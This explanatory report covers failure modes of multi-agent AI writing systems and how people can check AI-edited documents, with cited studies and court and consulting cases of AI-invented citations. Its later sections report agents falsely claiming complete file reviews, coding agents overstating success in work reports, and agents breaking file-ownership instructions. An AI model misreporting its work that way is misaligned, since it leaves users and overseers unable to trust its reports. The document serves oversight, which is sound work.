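The first weak point is the brief the orchestrator gives each agent. Suppose the user asked for a report on continuing operations, for the company's lenders. If the orchestrator tells one writer to "write the costs section for 2026", the writer doesn't learn that the report covers only continuing operations or that it is for lenders. Some briefs get the task itself wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, including 59 in which a manager agent assembled a team of experts. In ten of those 59, the failure began when the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task.

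Writers also make assumptions that the others need to know about. Say the company sold a division in June. The sales writer leaves the division out for the whole year, while the costs writer includes its costs up to June. Either choice might be defensible, but the profit margin in the summary is then based on sales that exclude the division and costs that include it for part of the year. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which one agent didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing.

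Agents can also work from outdated copies. Halfway through the job, the finance department corrects the total in the sales spreadsheet from 4.1 to 4.6 million. The sales writer opens the spreadsheet afterwards, but the outlook writer has already based its forecast on the old total. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that giving each agent its own files stops them from making clashing changes, but does not stop an agent from reading something that another is about to change.

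Two agents can also overwrite each other's changes. If the sales and costs writers both open a table of key figures, change their own rows and save the whole file, the second save restores the old values in the other writer's rows, possibly without an error message.

Finally, the checker may see only the finished text, which doesn't show that the costs include those of a sold division. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents did only superficial checks, even when told to be thorough. In one case, a checker passed a chess program because its code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. A checker of reports might likewise confirm that every table contains numbers without checking that the numbers are correct.

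### What the failure studies found

Cemri and colleagues produced MAST, the first taxonomy of multi-agent failures based on systematic observation. Six experts read 150 traces (records of agents at work), which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and grouped the failures they saw without starting from fixed categories. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 of the traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round.

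The experts' final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software for building or running teams of agents). Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

| Group | Share of recorded failures | Kinds of failure |
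|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%), stepping outside a role (1.5%) |
| Coordination | 32.4% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
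| Checking | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Withheld information and ignored input make up less than 3% of the total, though one might expect them to be the most common faults at a handoff. That figure probably understates how often information goes missing, because the same symptom can have several causes. For instance, if the costs writer doesn't know about the sold division, the orchestrator may have withheld the fact or lost it from its own context.

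MAST used old models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its failure rates of 41% to 86.7% are weak evidence about current products. The evidence that design matters is more likely to remain valid. In one framework, adding a check against the overall goal raised task success by 15.6% with the same model.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues analysed 3,211 failed debates, in which agents answered the same question, read each other's answers and revised their own. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to correct an error during the discussion. This is partly true by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not corrected it.

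Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed debates (35%). But agents stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. They agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Groups of agents also overruled a correct minority more than twice as often as they were persuaded by it.

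Access to evidence helped much more than extra agents did. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

Two problems from MAST persist, weak checking and a failure to act on what other agents know. We can't say whether they have become rarer, because the two studies used different categories and tasks. Pitre and colleagues tested open-weight models, some very small, in debates without shared files. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often leading agents would fail on an annual report, but they are a good reason not to treat agreement among agents as proof that the agents are right.

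### Where errors enter and what could catch them

In the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. The error was a wrong decision made with adequate information in 42% of runs, an invented fact or result in 26%, and a misread or dropped observation in 11%.

In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the same false belief.

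The researchers also judged which safeguards could have reached each error.

| Safeguard | Failed runs within reach | In the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checker that reads unused evidence | 74% | It opens the spreadsheets as well as the draft |
| Task and limits fixed in writing at the start | 67% | Every writer gets the limit to continuing operations |
| Rechecking beliefs against the real files | 43% | The outlook writer reopens the sales file before using its total |
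| Rules for stopping | 40% | A writer stops after two failed searches and reports the gap |
| A source for every stored fact | 38% | The orchestrator rejects a figure without a cell reference |
| Human review | 33% | The user settles how to treat the sold division |

These are judgements about recorded runs, since nobody repeated the runs with the safeguards in place. Claude did the labelling, nobody measured its agreement with human annotators, and the recordings come from collections published in 2025, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The order is still plausible, because the safeguards near the top bring in information that the agents had ignored or never received.

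Restarting from an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it after a restart. If the costs writer used the wrong limits because of its brief, the orchestrator has to correct the brief before asking for a new draft.

### Missing messages and incomplete ones

Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately damaged messages between agents, and report that 21% of failures across 29,000 runs gave no immediate signal. The original study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), bases that figure on only the 8,335 failures that had complete detection records, 20.7% of which gave no immediate signal.

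When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent, but none were silent when the final message didn't arrive at all. An orchestrator that receives no costs section will probably notice, but one that receives the section without its caveat about the sold division has no obvious reason to stop. The test was strict in that it counted some runs as failures for missing evidence even though the answer was right, but missing evidence is still a serious fault in a report that somebody has to verify.

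The researchers compared three ways of arranging the agents. Two had a single route from the agent that gathered the evidence to the final decision, and these succeeded in only about 3% of runs with damaged messages. The third also sent a copy of the evidence directly to the agent making the decision, and succeeded in 53.0% of these runs.

This advantage is much less general than it sounds, because five of the six faults in the main experiment occurred at the last handoff, where the extra copy helped. For faults at earlier handoffs, the arrangements differed by less than 0.7 percentage points, because both routes carried whatever the first agent had produced. In the annual report, sending the checker a second copy of the writer's notes protects against a bad summary by the orchestrator, but not against a figure the writer misread.

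Going back to the source can fix that second problem. In one part of the study, a check that rejected incomplete evidence and collected it again raised success on partial messages from 55.6% to 100%. In another, this kind of recovery worked in all 18 runs when the new evidence arrived undamaged, but in none when the fault affected every route. The orchestrator should therefore compare each handoff with a list of required items and have the agent reopen the source if one is missing.

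### Messages through an orchestrator or a shared workspace

In the annual report, every result goes through the orchestrator. This gives the user one place to set limits and approve changes, but the orchestrator has to read everything and decide what each writer needs. A shared workspace lets writers find each other's work directly.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a workspace, ScaleMAS, in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. Its agents have no assigned roles and don't message one another. Instead, each agent publishes its findings, with a short rationale and references to whatever they build on. Other agents can search the findings or open a specific one. Nobody can edit or delete a finding, and the system rejects any finding that cites something nonexistent or doesn't explain what each reference contributed. If the sales writer publishes "2026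 sales, without the division sold in June: $4.6 million", the costs writer can find it by searching for the division.

A search returns only a fixed number of findings, so an agent's reading doesn't grow with the size of the team. The ranking combines relevance with how much other agents have built on a finding:

score = citation weight + (relevance ÷ highest relevance of any finding)

Each new citation moves a finding's weight s part of the way towards 1, to s + α(1 − s), where α is between 0 and 1. All weights shrink over time, so findings that nobody uses any more move down the list.

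In a test similar to checking a long report, the researchers planted 20 contradictions in each of 16 collections of software documentation and asked agents to find them. With Claude-5-Sonnet, ScaleMAS found 10.6% with one agent and 57.5% with eight. On an easier version, with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it found 4.1% with one agent and 50.9% with 128. Two systems that put the whole group's output into every agent's context never found more than 7% with that model. The scoring didn't penalise false alarms, so a user might have to sort through many of them.

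Some of the improvement comes from running more agents. In a test of web research with four Qwen agents, accuracy was 38.0% without the workspace, 46.8% when each agent could read only its own findings, and 55.1% when they could read each other's.

ScaleMAS also did better than a system with an orchestrator when both used similar amounts of processing. When agents randomly missed one step in five, the orchestrator system lost more than half its score, because everything depended on one agent. In the contradiction test, eight ScaleMAS agents that missed two steps in five still scored higher than any rival system that missed none. A harness that restarted a failed orchestrator would probably narrow this gap.

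However, ScaleMAS agents share findings and then submit their own answers. The tests didn't have them write a document together, so the results support a shared workspace more for research than for editing. Frequently cited findings can also be wrong. Findings that named the right evidence received about twice as many citations as others, but if every writer uses the same wrong sales total, that total will rise in the ranking too.

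#### Editing the same file

Software can combine simultaneous edits automatically. *AgentRoom* (2026) does this for coding agents, and all copies become identical once they have received the same edits, but they can still contain contradictions. *S-Bus* (2026) argues that software cannot automatically merge two incompatible statements in ordinary language and preserve both. If one agent writes that deliveries take 30 days and another writes 45, someone has to find out which is true.

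Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, take a stricter approach with a system called STORM. It accepts a change only if, for every file g that the agent has read,

version the agent read(g) = current version(g)

Otherwise it rejects the change and shows the agent what is new. This would have stopped the outlook writer from saving a forecast based on the old spreadsheet, but it would not have detected that the sales and costs writers treated the sold division differently.

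In a test on software projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. Agents that worked in separate copies and merged them at the end passed 63.8%, agents that were only told to keep to their own files passed 65.4%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. According to the researchers, agents often broke the instruction to keep to their own files and silently overwrote each other's work, while separate copies postponed conflicts until they were hard to fix. With two other models, a single agent beat STORM on this average, so version checks do not guarantee that a team will do better than one agent.

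For an annual report, a mixed design makes sense. The orchestrator assigns and approves the work, the writers share findings and sources in a common folder, and only one agent changes the final file.

### How much a checker helps

Suppose each of the report's four parts has a 95% chance of being sound, and a fault in one makes a fault in another no more likely. The chance that all four are sound is

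0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Almost one report in five would contain a faulty part. Now add a checker that catches 60% of faults, and assume that every fault it catches is repaired correctly. The chance of a remaining fault in each part falls from 5% to 2% (0.05 × 0.4), so the chance that the whole report is sound rises to

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

This depends on the faults being independent, which they are not if all the agents rely on the same spreadsheet. The table shows what happens when that spreadsheet has a 5% chance of being wrong and the checker uses it too.

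| Cause of faults | Sound reports, no checker | Sound reports, with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes by the writers | 81% | 92% |
| The same mistakes, plus a possible error in the shared spreadsheet | 77% | 88% |
| Only the shared spreadsheet | 95% | 95% |

In the second row, even a checker that caught every writing mistake could not raise the figure above 95%. In the last row, which looks best, the checker adds nothing, and when the spreadsheet is wrong, all four parts are wrong together. Because they still agree with each other, comparing them gives false reassurance.

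A second checker has the same limitation. The chance that a fault gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checkers each miss 40% of faults independently, 16% get past both. If the second reads the same files in the same way as the first, and so misses 90% of what the first missed, 36% get through. One checker comparing the spreadsheet with the signed accounts would be more useful than three comparing the report with the spreadsheet.

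All these figures exclude faults that arise when sections are merged. The sales and costs sections could each be sound but still not belong in the same profit calculation.

### Seeing who did what

A product that shows only the finished report gives users little control over the agents that wrote it. To see who changed what, users need each writing agent's original draft and a record of every later change, with the agent's name and the time. Tracked changes in Word may not be enough, because agents that work through one account can all appear under the same name. Saving each draft as a separate file is a simple alternative.

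The record should also include what the harness did. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 recorded runs of one system. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25.

The user should be able to stop one writer without ending the whole job. If the outlook writer starts using an unreliable forecast, she can stop it and block further changes to its file while the other two continue. But stopping an agent does not remove the information it has already passed on. In 74 of the 95 failed runs, agents kept and reused the wrong information. She also needs a list of the sections that used the outlook writer's work, so that someone can recheck them.

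Models are unreliable at finding the source of an error afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%. Errors are much easier to trace if the agents record their sources as they work. *CoWriter* (2026), a system in which a user and an agent edit the same document, can link a claim to the supporting passage in a source. In ScaleMAS, the links go further back because each finding cites the earlier ones it used. If the profit margin in the annual report looks wrong, the user could follow such links from the summary to the costs section, and from there to the cell the writer read.

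### Briefs, ownership, sources and merge order

A written brief should contain the user's own request, because the orchestrator's version may omit something. For the costs writer, it might read:

> Write section 3, "Costs", of the 2026 annual report. The user's full request is attached. Leave out the division sold in June, including its costs from before the sale. Use only "Costs 2026 v3.xlsx". Give amounts in millions of dollars with one decimal place. Save your draft as "3 Costs.docx" and don't change any other file. Record the sheet and cell for every figure. If you need to make an assumption that could affect another section, send it to the orchestrator before you continue.

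Each file should have one owner. Each of the three writers owns its own draft, and the orchestrator owns the summary, the definitions, the table of key figures and the final report. To change one of the shared parts, a writer proposes new wording to the orchestrator. Since agents often ignore ownership rules that exist only in their instructions, the harness or the folder permissions should enforce them where possible. The source files should be read-only for everyone on the team.

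The orchestrator can keep the source record as a table with one row per fact. Writers send their entries to the orchestrator, so they don't overwrite each other's rows.

| Fact | Value | Source | Recorded by | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 sales, without the sold division | $4.6 million | Sales 2026 v3.xlsx, Summary, F12 | Sales writer | Sales, outlook, summary |
| 2026 costs, without the sold division | $3.7 million | Costs 2026 v3.xlsx, Totals, D20 | Costs writer | Costs, summary |

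The "Used in" column lets the user trace an error forwards. If cell F12 turns out to be wrong, she knows which three parts to correct.

The order of the merge matters because some sections depend on others:

1. The orchestrator locks the drafts and confirms that the source files are still the versions named in the briefs. If one has changed, its writer updates the draft first.
2. It compares the assumptions and source records before joining any text. When two writers disagree, it goes back to the source, or asks the user if the sources don't settle the question. A majority vote is no substitute.
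3. It adds the sales and costs sections, then has the outlook writer confirm that its forecast uses the agreed figures.
4. It writes the summary last, from the complete sections instead of the writers' notes.
5. The checker receives the merged report, the drafts, the source files and the user's original request, all read-only. It sends each fault to the owner of the affected file, and after the repair it rechecks every part that the source record lists for that fact.

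## Checking the finished document

A checking agent can approve a report that is still wrong, so the person who sends it out has to check it too. Five checks cover most of what can go wrong. The mechanical ones come first because they are quick and leave less to read closely.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the original | Altered, added or deleted text, and altered cells | A requested change with the wrong content, or a mistake already in the original |
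| Test the unchanged parts | Lost comments, formulas, fields or links | Wrong wording or numbers |
| Recalculate the figures | Totals and percentages that don't follow from the data | Correct arithmetic on the wrong data |
| Open the cited sources | Invented sources, misquoted figures, sources that don't support the point | Relevant sources the agent never used |
| Read for meaning | Contradictions, missing caveats, misleading emphasis | Small changes in fluent text |

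For the annual report, the user can run Word's Compare command on the saved original and the edited file. She expects six new figures and new page numbers, so a "not" deleted from section 5 is easy to spot. For a workbook, she can put the old and new versions of a sheet in one file and use a formula to flag every cell that differs. She should compare formulas as well as values, because an agent may have replaced a formula with its current result.

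*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revisions, points out that ordinary text matching highlights surface changes rather than changes of meaning. Changing "30 days" to "45 days" looks no more important than changing "start" to "begin", so the user has to pick out the important changes herself. A text comparison can also leave out parts of the file, so she tests the file's native structure separately.

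A reviewer recalculating figures should start from the source data rather than the totals in the report. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that AI can produce errors that repeat consistently. If an agent copies a wrong growth formula into 40 rows, the results look consistent with each other, but calculating one of them by hand exposes the error.

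She confirms that each cited source exists, contains the quoted fact and supports the argument. Finally, she reads the document alongside her original request. By then she knows what changed, so she can concentrate on what the changes mean. For example, the new sales total may contradict a sentence about "a difficult year" that the agent correctly left alone.

### When tracked changes are incomplete

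Word records only the edits that an agent makes while Track Changes is on. If the agent runs a script on the file outside Word, or turns tracking on halfway through, some edits won't be tracked. The user may then see six tracked revisions, accept them, and never look at a paragraph that the agent rewrote without tracking. A partial record can be worse than none because it draws the user's attention away from the untracked edits.

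The user can check whether the agent tracked all its edits by making a copy of the edited file, rejecting every tracked change in it, and comparing the resulting text with the saved original. Any difference is an edit that the agent didn't record.

### How far a spot check goes

Suppose an agent has filled 200 cells in a workbook from scanned invoices. The user can't check them with a formula, and she has time to compare only 20 with the invoices. If she picks them at random, her chance of finding at least one error is

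1 − C(N − w, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where N is the number of cells, w the number of wrong ones, n the number she checks, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one wrong cell, this is simply 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. With five, she misses them all only if all five are among the 180 cells she didn't check:

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196) ≈ 41%

| Wrong cells out of 200 | Checking 20 | Checking 50 | Checking 100 |
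|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% | 97% |
| 20 | 89% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Checking a small random sample will usually reveal that a job went badly wrong, but finding no errors is weak evidence that it went well. If five of 200 cells are wrong, a reviewer would have to check 90 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Even if 26 were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in 20.

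She can improve the odds by also choosing some cells deliberately, such as the largest amounts, the figures the report quotes, and one cell from each block of copied formulas. If the values came from another spreadsheet instead of scanned pages, she could compare all 200 with a lookup formula and would not need a sample.

A full comparison with the original workbook finds every altered cell, however many thousands there are, so she can use it to catch changes to cells that should have stayed the same. But it will also show all 200 filled cells as changed, whether they are right or wrong, so she needs to check those against the invoices.

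Users can apply the same mathematics to decide how long to keep checking an agent that seems reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) explains that ruling out an error rate above q with 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ q checks in a row without an error. Someone who can tolerate one faulty document in 100 would need about 300 error-free documents in a row, all from the same kind of job. Few office users have that many, so most have no statistical basis for skipping the review.

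### What people miss

Few experiments have tested how people check an agent's edits to a Word or Excel file, so the best evidence comes from similar tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that looks up information on the web, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task, participants used the agent to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

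The researchers then tried three ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. The tasks differed between the three displays, so this ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

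In the last study, participants judged some answers using the agent's ordinary log and others using an improved display that added a checklist and highlighted the evidence. Each person judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Ordinary log | Checklist and highlighted evidence |
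|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improved display saved a little time, but people missed just as many errors and felt more confident when they missed one. The study is small, and its participants knew some answers might be wrong, which a busy office worker could easily forget.

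Highlighting had a similar effect in *HoT* (2025), which marked the facts in a question that an answer relied on. With the highlights, people checked arithmetic and reading-comprehension answers in 47 seconds on average, about 15 seconds faster than without them. They recognized 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, and the highlights tended to make them believe an answer was right.

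Showing sources helps only if people open them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants had about 20 minutes to work with an assistant that linked its claims to evidence in research papers. Over half said a lack of time kept them from using the links properly, and one said the time limit had made them depend on the AI more. But links do make checking easier for people who intend to do it. In a study with eight people, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that participants without source passages often resorted to keyword search.

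Well-written text may also get less scrutiny. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones. The paper attributes this mainly to features of the text, such as readability. Some of those abstracts may have needed less editing. But an agent's wrong sentences usually read as smoothly as its correct ones, so reviewers can't rely on style to find errors.

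Human review can still be very effective when the reviewer knows what the document should contain. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a note. Omissions were especially hard to find because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

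A user can check figures more reliably by looking up each one in the source before she looks at the agent's version. She then compares two numbers rather than judging whether the agent's number seems reasonable.

Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If someone reviews every result, the work can be at most 3.7 times faster (404 ÷ 109), however good the model is.

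### When a second model helps

A second model is most useful as a checker when it makes different mistakes from the first or reads evidence the first did not use. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested whether several leading models and two commercial review tools could find 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93, including 22 that the best one missed.

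All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. A user who still has the original document can find deletions by comparing the two files, so the comparison and the second model complement each other. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several systems check the same document.

A model's instructions also affect how many errors it finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on manuscripts with 145 known errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the contents. With the ordinary request, neither model caught any case where a manuscript described a trend in the wrong direction. Current models should do much better.

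Lijo shows that the result of a check depends heavily on whether the checker opens the sources. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. Some briefs contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time. In the first test, Lijo limited the number of lookups and used 25 faulty briefs at each limit.

| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures corrected |
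|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

In another test, the reviewer chose how much to check, and 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When he told it the rate was only 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the wrong figures got through because it hadn't looked up those lines.

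The prompt also stated the penalty for each lookup and each missed error, so the reviewer skipped checks partly because it was following the prompt. Users should still avoid telling a checking model that the draft comes from a reliable agent or that someone has already reviewed it, and they should specify which items it has to look up.

A second model used as a checker shares the first one's error when both receive the same faulty input, such as extracted text that is missing a footer. Choosing a model from another company doesn't solve this. The checker needs the original file, opened in a different way if possible.

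The checker should also report problems instead of correcting them. In tests on Chinese professional writing, *CLFEC* (2026) found that one correction method made more than one edit per 100 characters in error-free text. A method that had the model list its tasks before editing cut unnecessary changes by about 64%. If a checker rewrites the report, the user has to restart her own comparison.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

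An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it did the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five jobs that required reviewing a set of files. One job resembled ordinary office work, turning a software team's list of pending tasks into a planning brief. The others involved mathematical proofs and code. All the files for a job fitted in the model's context window, and the researchers recorded which files each agent opened.

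In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to read a single distinctive line from at least one file. At the end of those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of cases, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five.

The researchers had also planted problems in the files. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of these problems, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but at least their users knew. Requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, agents hid this in their final message at least 83% of the time with all six models tested.

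Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates overstate how often it happens when an agent edits a single report. They are more relevant to a request such as "read these 40 contracts and list the end dates".

False reports are also common in real use, at least in programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. Of 339 such claims that agents had admitted to when challenged, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent said its change ensured that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the program and got the same error, because the agent's code discarded every instruction it should have run. Resolving such problems took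 an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of agent time.

A model can catch many of an agent's unfaithful claims if it has the full record of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with that record. It scored 93% on 419 reports, on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Both methods need the record, so they don't work for a user who has only the closing message.

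For a job with many files, the user can ask for a table with one row per file, giving the extracted value, the page and a short quotation. If the agent skipped a file, she can see that its row is missing, which she couldn't tell from a summary like "I reviewed all 40 contracts." The agent could still invent a row, so she should open a few files at random, including some where it reported finding nothing.

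### Who answers for unchecked work

Courts hold the person who submits a document responsible for its contents. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings about AI-invented material. An early prominent case was Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023, for which the database lists ten court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

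The number of rulings has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill's analysis of the database. Some of the growth may come from courts checking more carefully. Many entries involve people who represented themselves, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were careless. The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and it omits invented material that nobody noticed.

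Output from specialist software still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools invented material at rates of 17–33%. It also describes a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

A lawyer can be responsible for text they did not write. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over invented authorities in a brief. One of the three had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not impose on him the $3,000 sanction that the other two received.

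Invented material can also get past several people. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in Payne v. State, a murder case in which Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The court threw out the trial court's order, sent the case back and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it.

Consultants are similarly accountable to their clients. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces welfare rules. After Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, an academic noticed errors in it. According to a journalist's enquiry that DEWR later released, six pages of the report cited two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article and, according to the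 enquiry, cited it for a point it didn't make.

Deloitte told the government that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code. The errors therefore probably came from routine editing work, the kind of task people delegate because it seems harmless.

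DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that the Finance Department confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing and put the whole contract at A$440,000, so the refund was about 22% of the contract. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following its own review processes and did not blame the software.

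Checking the report afterwards was also difficult. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and in September 2025 the firm supplied a corrected version, saying that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. But DEWR's page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), shows that the department had to replace that version in February 2026 with one containing further corrections.
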